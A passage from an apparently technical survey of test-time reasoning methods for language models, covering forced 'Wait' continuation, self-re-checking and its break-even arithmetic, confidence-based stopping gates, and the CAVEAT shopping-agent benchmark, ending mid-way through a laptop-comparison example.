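Outside math, forcing a model to "wait" even once can make its output worse. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, added one "wait" to the reasoning of eight models. They scored the translations with four metrics under two token budgets, and 55 of the 64 scores fell. The scores are not independent, since the metrics rate the same translations, but the direction is fairly clear. A translation has no single right answer to recover, so more reasoning may replace a good phrase with a worse one.

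### When a model has learned to stop early

Forcing should work best on a model whose training has made it stop too soon. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the version of Qwen3.5-4B they had trained under a 4,000-token cap. They removed its final answer, added "Wait" and repeated this up to four times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per question.

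Forcing the model to keep reasoning did not restore its accuracy on competition math, but it raised the model's scores by 2.7 points on GPQA (science) and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench (programming). The model had been about nine points behind the original on both, so forcing recovered about a third of the loss in science and a little over half in programming.

When runs often hit their token limit, making the model answer helps far more than extending its reasoning. With a limit of only 4,000 tokens, forcing the same model to keep reasoning lowered its accuracy by 36.1 points on math and 51.0 on GPQA, presumably because it often ran out of tokens before it could answer again. Making the original model answer when it reached 4,000 tokens raised its GPQA score by 56.2 points.

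*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests a different kind of damaged model, one whose training included repeated solutions, which left it unusually fragile under further training. Forcing with "Wait" recovered 41% of the extra loss after one kind of further training but only 6.5% after another. It also lowered the accuracy of the undamaged models, usually by 1.1 to 2.5 points and in one case by 9.3. A developer who applies forcing to every model to repair a few may therefore lose accuracy overall.

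### Choosing the cue

Muennighoff and colleagues compared several cues over two rounds. With "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than with "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and all three cues gave the same GPQA score. Suppressing the stop without adding any word lowered MATH500 from 93.0% to 90.2% and GPQA from 57.6% to 55.1%. A cue seems to help, but these results don't show that "Wait" is better than "Hmm".

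Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, trained a cue instead of choosing one. They added a new token to the vocabulary, with the same starting values as "Wait", and used reinforcement learning on 40,000 math problems to adjust only the list of numbers that represents it. The harness inserts this token wherever it would have inserted "Wait". The table shows accuracy with up to three forced rounds and a limit of 9,216 tokens.

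| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, grade-school math | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, grade-school math | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, grade-school math | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

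The learned token helped where "Wait" already helped and otherwise made no clear difference. Ringel and colleagues therefore suggest trying "Wait" first, since training the token took about five days per model and requires access to the model's weights. AIME may have been an unfair test, because its problems are hard enough that the models often used much of the token limit before the harness could force them to keep reasoning.

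A more explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again", did no better. It lowered the 1.5B model's score on grade-school math from 78.1% to 76.1%.

The scoring method can reverse the conclusion. A common script accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. Under that rule, "Wait" lowered the 1.5B model's score on grade-school math from 66.0% to 62.9%, and the learned token raised it to 80.9%. When another model checked the answers that the script couldn't read, "Wait" helped slightly, and the learned token's gain shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6 because much of the apparent improvement had been better formatting.

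### Choosing the number of rounds

In Ringel and colleagues' table, the 7B model gained about a point on AIME 2024 from "Wait" when allowed three rounds. The same model lost more than four points in Aghajohari and colleagues' test, which allowed 20. The token limits also differed, so the number of rounds may not fully explain the different results, but that explanation fits the rise and fall that Ghosal and colleagues found.

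The best number of rounds depends on the model and the task, so it isn't safe to copy a published one. Developers should choose the number using a separate set of questions, because choosing it by test scores will overstate the gain.

A developer can also force further reasoning only in runs that seem to need it. Nogueira and colleagues describe a method that checks the model's certainty whenever it tries to stop. The harness makes the model write a short answer and uses the lowest token probability in that answer as the certainty. If the answer is 204 and the model gives its three digits probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the certainty is 0.60. The harness adds "Wait" if the certainty is below a threshold such as 0.99, and otherwise lets the model stop.

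This saves tokens, but forcing a model to continue until it is certain can make it certain of a wrong answer. In their experiments, average certainty kept rising towards 1 after accuracy had leveled off. A more modest rule is to continue only the runs that have no answer yet. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, "Wait" did least to repair the damage from one kind of further training. After that training, the model scored 37.6% under the more modest rule and 26.1% under a rule that also continued short runs with an answer.

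### Continuing the old chain or starting again

Appending "Wait" leaves all of the model's earlier reasoning in the context, including its mistakes. The alternative is to restart the model with only part of that reasoning.

Aghajohari and colleagues' own method, Delethink, has the model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the harness keeps the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 or so, and deletes the rest. The model continues until it stops on its own. On AIME 2024, Delethink scored 37.2% with the 1.5B model and 64.1% with the 7B model, well above normal reasoning and "Wait". The paper is unclear about how much compute each method used, because its text refers to equal compute budgets while the table's caption says that each method used its own scaling procedure.

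Restarting may work partly by changing when the model tends to stop. Aghajohari and colleagues applied 8,000-token chunks to a model that had learned to reason within 24,000 tokens, and accuracy rose by nearly four points. With 16,000-token chunks, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the shorter context makes the model act as if it still has plenty of room to reason. The method has a weakness on tasks such as crosswords, where the model may need words it found thousands of tokens earlier.

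*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a summary instead of the last few thousand tokens. The model attempts the problem, summarizes the attempt in a paragraph or two, discards it and tries again from the summary. After training for this procedure, a 4B model's accuracy on a hard math competition rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. This gain is much larger than any "Wait" experiment has shown, but it required special training and 32 times as many tokens.

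*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) compares the two approaches at equal token budgets. On math, a 4B model with 128,000 tokens scored 7.7 points higher using eight attempts linked by learned summaries than using a single long chain. The difference was 4.1 points for a 1.5B model with slightly fewer tokens. Some of the advantage may come from training the summaries rather than from restarting.

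A restart can still pass on a mistake if the summary presents a wrong answer as settled. The next attempt then begins with that answer, which makes primacy bias more likely. Including the reasons for the answer and any unresolved doubts in the summary should make the mistake easier to find.

### More text or more evidence

A chain of thought draws only on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. Extending it can correct a mistake, work out a consequence or retrieve a fact the model did not recall at first, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Counting the letters in "raspberry" needs no outside information, but finding the date when the French reached the area around Philipsburg may. Adding "Wait" might have led Search-R1 to identify the date it had as the Dutch one, but it would then have needed another search unless it could recall the French date.

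Tests on factual questions support this distinction. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) evaluated 14 reasoning models. It forced some of them through as many as 12 rounds of "Wait" and raised the effort setting or thinking budget of others. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy, and in many cases it led to more invented facts.

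An agent with tools can get new information. When it tries to finish, the harness can reject the reply and require another search, or run its code and return the errors. Developers can also force tool calls during training. In the "Wait" experiments above, the model could not look anything up as it continued, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether forced search helps.

Requiring another search does not guarantee new evidence, though. The agent may repeat an earlier query, or look only for support for an answer it has already chosen, as the agent that chose the wrong television drama did. The harness should therefore count new sources and new tokens separately in each round.

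The test for early stopping resumes stopped runs with and without further searching. A developer can add a third group that reasons further without tools. If reasoning alone helps as much as searching, the model already had the facts but misused them. If only searching helps, adding "Wait" will mostly waste tokens.

### How the harm shows up in a log

Aghajohari and colleagues describe a run in which the model reached the right answer well within its budget and gave the same answer after each of the next two forced rounds. In the following round, it reworked parts of the problem it had already solved and ended with a wrong answer. The harness returned this last answer, although the previous three were right.

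By recording the answer after every round, the developer can count how often a right answer becomes wrong and how often a wrong answer becomes right. A total score can hide both changes. In Ringel and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2024, the learned token and normal reasoning each got about 9% of answers right that the other got wrong. Some of those differences may be chance, since the answers came from random sampling.

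*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model keeps correcting itself without reaching a conclusion. One 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode. Some of these runs end up repeating the same words exactly, and a simple detector catches them. Others keep rephrasing remarks such as "Let me start over" until the budget runs out. The detector misses these, which makes loops hard to count. Suppressing the repeated words does not help if the model lacks the fact it needs to recall.

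When a model keeps restating the same answer, it uses tokens and fills the context with copies of that answer, which can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. A round that adds no new calculation, source or objection provides no better reason to accept the answer.

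## Asking a model to re-check its answer

In a re-check, the harness shows the model its own answer, asks it to look for mistakes, and lets it keep or replace the answer. This gives the model a specific task, whereas adding "Wait" only makes it continue. A re-check is corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged. It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so re-checking raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

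### The break-even point

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. A re-check repairs a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

gain = (1 − p)c − pb,

which is zero when p = c / (b + c). Re-checking every answer helps a model whose accuracy is below that point and hurts one whose accuracy is above it.

If a re-check repairs 10% of wrong answers (c = 0.10) and spoils 3% of right ones (b = 0.03), the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 77%. For a model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, the re-check repairs 30 of the 300 wrong answers and spoils 21 of the 700 right ones, a net gain of 9. For a model that gets 90% right, it repairs 10 of 100 wrong answers and spoils 27 of 900 right ones, so accuracy falls by 1.7 points.

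This calculation gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and repairing a wrong one. If spoiling one does λ times as much harm as repairing one does good, the break-even point becomes c / (c + λb). With λ = 2 it drops to 62.5%, so re-checking does more harm than good even for the 70% model.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) used the same formula and measured how re-checking changed the answers of 29 open-weight models. The table shows five cases, with break-even points calculated from the published counts. The reading test, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

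| Model and test | First answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even point | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school math | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school math | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
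| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, grade-school math | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a much larger share of its wrong answers than Olmo did, but it also changed nearly four times as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy still fell. Phi-4 lost only four answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. Re-checking lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

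The repair rate may depend on how good the model is. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of re-checking, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then made no further progress. If this holds generally, re-checking becomes less useful as models improve, because they have fewer errors to fix and the remaining ones are harder. However, the five cases in the table show no clear trend of this kind.

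### Gains that don't come from finding mistakes

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model found its mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 17.4% before the re-check is suspiciously low, since Garcia's much smaller Qwen model solved 56% of its grade-school math problems. The prompt or token limit probably limited the first attempt, and the re-check gave the model a second chance. Zhang also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a model could gain by restating the same answer in the right format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such format repairs can be mistaken for self-correction, and measures them separately from changes in content.

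When nearly all the first answers are wrong, even careless changes can raise the score. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had DeepSeek V3.1 re-check its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, although the model abandoned 63% of its right answers. Because so few of its first answers were right, correcting 17% of the wrong ones more than made up for the loss. On a question with five options, a random guess would also be right 20% of the time.

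### How often reasoning models correct themselves

Reasoning models often re-check their answers without being told to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 runs from each model on five mathematics datasets, some much harder than others. Another language model extracted the lines that stated a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of the extractions.

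Kang and colleagues treat the text between one candidate answer and the next as a re-check, and sort re-checks into five types.

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of the re-checks confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected an error. The models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after stating their first answer, and these tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

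The 2% figure understates how useful re-checking is. Many first answers were right, and re-checking a right answer can't correct it. Models also repeat their re-checks. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms it nine times, only one re-check in ten is corrective, even though that one determined the final answer.

The gain in accuracy is a better measure. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, which saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH500, the easiest dataset, it cut the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. Some of this difference may be due to the detector, which could misclassify an intermediate result as an answer and stop the model too soon.

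The models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where errors were more likely. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in four models. They also found that 85% to 95% of the models' checks of intermediate results confirmed those results.

Both groups tried to remove only the useless checks. Kang and colleagues added a second small model that predicts from the question alone whether to stop at the first candidate answer or the third. This reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points. Long and colleagues kept a record of past re-checks and interrupted a new one when similar checks had rarely found an error. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. Skipping routine checks of intermediate steps seems safer than cutting off everything after the first answer.

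### Training on re-checks improves the first answer

Models trained on long runs full of re-checks do better, which is odd if re-checks correct so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on solutions with different numbers of re-checks. They took runs that had stated the correct answer more than six times and made six datasets by cutting the runs off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest solutions covered 6,754 questions, compared with 3,405 for the one with the longest.

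Training on the longest solutions produced models that were 4.05 points more accurate than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and re-checks for only 0.3, even though the models had learned to re-check at length, using about 5,600 more tokens per run. Kang and colleagues suggest that re-checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

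They also tried to teach models to correct wrong answers. For about 6,000 problems, they had one run that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one, and they varied the share of corrective runs from none to all. This made little difference. At every share, the Llama model had a 5% to 6% chance of following a wrong answer with a right one, and the Qwen model about 4%. Reinforcement learning on two other models also mostly improved first answers, raising their accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but the gain from re-checks by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

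### Checking with nothing new to go on

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to improve their reasoning by criticizing their own work without outside feedback, and sometimes got worse. Some earlier successes had relied on the correct answers for feedback, which a user wouldn't have.

That finding is too broad for current models, because some answers are easy to check even without feedback. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on satisfiability problems, which ask for a true or false value for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only means going through the clauses. Re-checking raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. When b is zero,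 the break-even point is 100%, so re-checking can help even a model that is nearly always right.

The benefit was much less reliable elsewhere. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning task, the gains tended to be larger where other models had rated the answers as easier to verify.

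Models asked to critique their own reasoning often give it a stock approval instead. In *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), two models with about 70 billion parameters paused every three steps to fill in a five-point checklist about their own reasoning. Huang audited 100 of these checklists and found that in 90 the model gave a stock reply that there were no issues and it was on track. The checklist changed the answer in one of 60 runs for one model and in none of 60 for the other. Neither model did better with the checklist than without it in any of six subject areas, though each comparison had only ten problems. In separate tests of self-critique methods, models accepted at least 76% of the wrong answers they reviewed.

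Huang also compared two established methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, on 300 problems. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes and revises its own output for three rounds. In Reflexion, it tries again after feedback from its environment, such as test results. The two models averaged 15.0% with ordinary reasoning, 13.4% with Self-Refine, and 19.2% with Reflexion. A harness that passed math and finance problems to Python code reached 28.0%, but that improvement came from better calculation rather than better checking.

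### Repeating the same mistake

A model may identify its answer as wrong and still be unable to correct it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball puzzle. The questions could not come from existing versions of the test that includes this puzzle. Three of the eight models also judged all the questions, including their own. Each of the eight then had to explain its failures and try again.

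The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the judges sent back only the failed questions, so the second attempt could not make a valid question invalid. The models repaired about 27% of their failures, not much more than the 23% success rate of their first attempts. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice the models wrote for themselves.

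When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced 75%, but the excess of about 11 points still suggests that the models often did not act on their own explanations. One model falsely said that a puzzle about lily pads did not belong to the test, and submitted the puzzle again after the judges had rejected it.

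### Asking for the cause of the error

A more specific request may work better. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) first looked at what the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after giving an answer. R1's checks corrected only five answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

The researchers then took 62 runs in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off each run after that answer and asked the model to identify what had caused the error, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. They also gave it examples of how to do this. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

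This is a promising result, but the researchers used the prompt only on answers they knew to be wrong. A model that must explain an error may invent one when its answer is right. R1 got 87% of the AIME problems right, so by the break-even formula, a prompt with a 69% repair rate would raise accuracy if it spoiled fewer than about 10% of right answers. On the easier MATH problems, where R1 got 96.3% right, the limit would be about 2.7%. The experiment also did not test simply having the model try again, so some of the 43 corrections might have happened without the prompt.

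### Why it matters where the error is

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why locating an error can matter. Suppose a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q. The model then gets the whole solution right with probability qⁿ. If q = 0.8 and n = 30, that is about 0.12%, so a model that started over after each failure would need about 800 attempts on average.

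Now suppose each step offers two options, so there are 2³⁰ possible solutions. If the model learns only that the last step of an attempt was wrong, it can rule out one of them, compared with half if it learns that the first step was wrong.

Wolf and colleagues assume that each time a re-check marks a step as wrong, the step's score falls by a fixed amount η. This multiplies the model's likelihood of taking that step again, relative to the alternatives, by e^(−η). With η = 1, three such marks reduce it to about 5% of its original value.

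Under this assumption, if re-checks find the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to n × W instead of exponentially with n, where n is the number of steps and W is the number of options at each step. It also depends on how reliable the re-checks are and how unlikely the right steps were to begin with. But if the re-checks find only errors in the second half of the solution, the chance of getting the first step right stays the same for 2^(n/2) attempts, or 32,768 attempts for a 30-step solution.

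In this theory, praise is riskier than criticism. If a re-check endorses a wrong step and makes the model more likely to repeat it, a correct solution becomes less likely. The stock "no issues" replies in Huang's experiment might cause this harm, but nobody has tested whether they do.

The theory optimistically assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real models do, and that the resulting loops account for many failed runs. In their tests on simple arithmetic and equations, a small model often found the earliest error but sometimes picked a later step. Errors in open-ended research are surely harder to locate.

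### Feedback that names the fault

Outside feedback can help a model find an error it would otherwise miss. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 81 optimization problems. The models had to write programs that solve a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones. A program passed if it finished within 60 seconds, followed the prescribed method and came within 1% of the best possible result. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, read the code to judge whether it followed the method.

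Of the 972 combinations of model and problem, 853 passed on the first attempt. The researchers retried the other 119 in two ways. In one, the model started again from the original task. In the other, it first diagnosed the failure from its code, the program's output and the judge's comments, then used that diagnosis to revise the code.

| Total solved after | Starting again | Revising with feedback |
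|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 853 | 853 |
| 2 attempts | 920 | 947 |
| 3 attempts | 936 | 963 |
| 10 attempts | 963 | 970 |

Revising with feedback therefore worked as well in three attempts as starting again did in ten. It worked best when the feedback was specific about the fault. After the judge rejected a program's method, it accepted the next revision in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 40 of 101 when the model started again. When a program's result was too far from the best one, the feedback was only that it had to improve, and the next revision passed in 25 of 64 cases.

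In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a program to work out how to cut stock material into ordered sizes, and the program found a solution that used 87 pieces. This was the best possible number, but the program labeled it optimal without proving it. After reading the judge's comments, the model added the missing check and got the same 87 pieces. When it started again without the comments, it made the same unproven claim in all ten attempts.

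That model and that rule account for much of the advantage. If the researchers had accepted good solutions with unproven claims, the lead after three attempts would have shrunk from 27 to 10. The revising models also saw their previous code, so the feedback may not explain the whole advantage. Revision also used more tokens for nine of the 11 models with comparable figures. The results still show that current models can act on a specific objection, even one they repeatedly fail to raise themselves.

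### Handing over the decisive passage

When a model re-checks a factual answer, it often lacks a source. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether a source helps two search agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, recover from a wrong answer. They used about 25 questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory. In half the runs, the conversation began with that wrong answer, presented as the agent's own best guess.

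Even when the page with the right answer was at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers put a passage directly into the prompt, a decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. The samples were small, and Nemotron's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 40 points.

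Nemotron gained less, largely because it often didn't stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, it searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. A rule that ended the search once Nemotron had the evidence might have helped more than another source.

A developer can't normally supply the decisive passage, because that requires knowing the answer. The experiment shows roughly how much an agent could gain from better searching and reading. A tool that checks a specific claim, such as whether a product meets the buyer's requirements, is a more practical source of new information.

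Showing a model its earlier answer can also lower its accuracy. In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the right answer. When the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, while the other three models lost two points or less. When the user insisted that the wrong answer was right, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed. This is a kind of anchoring, which a second model avoids by solving the question without seeing the first answer.

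### Choosing what to re-check, and how

The wording of a re-check instruction affects how many wrong answers a model corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for re-checking the same answers on the reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to change the answer added more new errors than corrections.

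Strongly encouraging a model to keep its answer can make a re-check useless. In one of Zhang's math tests, OLMo-3-7B was told to keep its first answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. Only 533 of its 1,319 first answers were right, but the re-check didn't correct any of the wrong answers or change any right answers to wrong ones. In 432 cases, the model made no explicit decision and the harness kept the first answer by default.

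Another option is to re-check only the answers that seem doubtful. In the earlier example, the model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, with c = 0.10 and b = 0.03. If a confidence test selects 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, re-checking those answers repairs 6 and spoils about 3. The net gain is about 3 answers, compared with a loss of 17 from re-checking every answer. This assumes that c and b stay the same for the selected answers, although doubtful right answers may be easier to spoil.

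Zhang's results with such filters were mixed. Re-checking every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading test from 80.8% to 72.3%, but using a trained filter raised it to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, re-checking every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the filter eliminated the entire gain. Zhang could not confirm that all the filters were tested on questions absent from their training data, so the successes may be overstated.

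A developer can measure b and c by recording whether each answer is right before and after the re-check, on questions with known answers. As in the test for early stopping, the developer also needs a control in which the model simply answers again, here using as many tokens as the re-check. The test also needs many questions that the model gets right. If the true spoiling rate is 3%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 right answers. With only 100, it would be hard to tell a harmless re-check from one that lowers accuracy.

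## Requiring evidence before a search may end

A stopping gate can make an agent keep searching when it hasn't yet opened the page with the better answer, a problem that a re-check can do little to fix.

In the basic agent loop, a run ends whenever the model signals that it is finished. A gate adds an explicit condition for stopping, such as having opened every page of results. A gate can also end a run that the model would have continued.

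| Kind of condition | What must be true before the run ends | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or stability | The model gives its answer a high probability, or keeps giving the same answer | A confident mistake |
| Coverage | Every part of the question has evidence behind it | A part that nobody listed |
| Exhaustion | The agent has seen every option, or new searches bring up nothing new | Evidence that its queries can't reach |
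| Checklist | Every item of required work has passed its test | Work missing from the list, or items marked as done without a test |

### Stopping when the model is confident

Confidence is convenient to check because it requires no outside information, but it is also the stopping condition closest to the model's own assessment of whether it is finished. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, DEER. When the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", the harness makes it give a trial answer, and the reasoning ends if the probability of that answer passes a threshold. Another method, Dynasor, ends the reasoning once the trial answers stop changing.

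Shen and Yao compared both methods with uninterrupted reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, followed by the number of tokens relative to full reasoning.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% | 67.8%, 0.87× | 69.3%, 1.52× |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 70.6%, 0.82× | 70.5%, 1.26× |

DEER saved tokens but lost two to three points of accuracy. Dynasor lost accuracy and used more tokens than letting the model finish, probably because the count includes the text the model rereads for each trial answer.

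Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, DEER used 71% fewer tokens and accuracy changed by 1.5 points or less. On MuSiQue, which has similar questions, accuracy fell by 7.3 points with both models.

Shen and Yao's counts of disagreements between Qwen3-8B's early and final answers explain some of this. On MuSR, the early answer was right on two more of the 200 questions than the final answer, so stopping early should gain one point, which is what DEER gained. On MMLU-Pro, the final answer was right on 11 more of the 350 questions, so stopping early should lose 3.1 points, and DEER lost 3.4. Confidence is a good reason to stop only if further reasoning would rarely have corrected the answer, and the confidence score doesn't measure that.

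Wei and colleagues tested DEER on four Qwen3 models with competition math and graduate science questions. It saved only 5% to 10% of the tokens on average, and the change in accuracy ranged from +1.3 to −2.5 points. Their own method instead stops the reasoning when the end-of-thinking token is among the five most probable next tokens, or when it has ranked fairly high for several sentences. This saved 24% to 44% of the tokens, and average accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of full reasoning.

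These savings are useful on problems that a model can solve by reasoning alone. In a search, though, a model can be confident because it hasn't yet found the evidence against its answer.

### CAVEAT's matched shops

*CAVEAT* tests agents in nine simulated marketplaces, including a general store, a grocery service and a site for short-term lodging. Each request sets hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference.

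Each task has two versions with the same request, products and prices. The neutral version lists products in an order unrelated to which one is best. The other version uses eight common selling techniques, including sponsored slots, a ranking that favors certain products, and listed prices that leave out the cost of a required option. It contains no false information, but it always promotes products other than the best one.

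Models from five families bought the best product in 78.6% of 780 runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the shops that promoted certain products. They bought a promoted product in 62.8% of runs, compared with 1.3% for the same products when the shop didn't promote them.

The techniques that control what the agent sees first reduced its success the most. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product in all 60 neutral runs. Sponsored slots alone reduced this to 38, a biased ranking to 45, and incomplete prices to 50. Each of the other five techniques reduced it by between one and six runs. All eight together left 31 successes, only seven fewer than sponsored slots alone.

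More reasoning helped when the store had only about 70 products per task. With all eight selling techniques in use, Sol's success rate rose from 51.7% at low effort to 90.0% at high effort. In the hard version, which has 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol at high effort succeeded in 90% of neutral runs. With the selling techniques, all 50 of its runs ended on page 1 and failed.

These runs could have continued, since no run in the study reached the 250-step limit. The best product was always reachable through the shop's pages, filters and sorting.

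### How the first page affects the choice

In one experiment, the researchers moved a single inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. Agents visited it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48 runs, up from none. The extra visits alone can't explain the increase in purchases, because even if all 15 had led to a purchase, 33 purchases would remain unexplained.

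Agents may have stopped before finding anything better (premature termination), favored the product because they saw it first (primacy bias), or taken the sponsored label as a sign of quality. The purchase counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

Another experiment changed only the order in which the request stated two equally important preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol did ten runs with each order on each of the five hard tasks. When preference A came first, the agent in 45 of 50 runs bought whichever product it had inspected was best on A. When B came first, it bought the one best on B in 41 of 50 runs.

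This is primacy bias in how the agent reads a request, and it could affect the agent's choice because the search stopped early. Every run stopped within the first three pages, and none reached the product that was best on both preferences. An agent that found that product would not have had to choose between the two preferences.

More searching can't fix every failure, however. In 23 unsuccessful runs, the agent found the best product but misread, forgot or misjudged a fact and so ruled the product out. Most often, it confused the list price with the price the buyer would pay.

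### A fixed specification and a verification tool

In CAVEAT's remedy, the model turns the request into a written specification before browsing. The specification lists the hard requirements, the preferences, and only those priorities that the user stated, and it stays fixed for the whole run.

The other part is a tool that the agent may call before buying. To use it, the agent must quote either the total number of products or the complete row of page numbers, to show that it has covered all the results. It must also submit every product it can't rule out. It may rule a product out for failing a requirement, or because another product is at least as good on every preference and better on one. The tool approves only a product that is best under the specification, and missing or conflicting facts block approval.

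Suppose the agent has found three laptops that meet every requirement:

| Laptop | Weight | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 kg | 10 hours |
| B | 1.2 kg | 12 hours |
| C | 1.3 kg | 11 hours |

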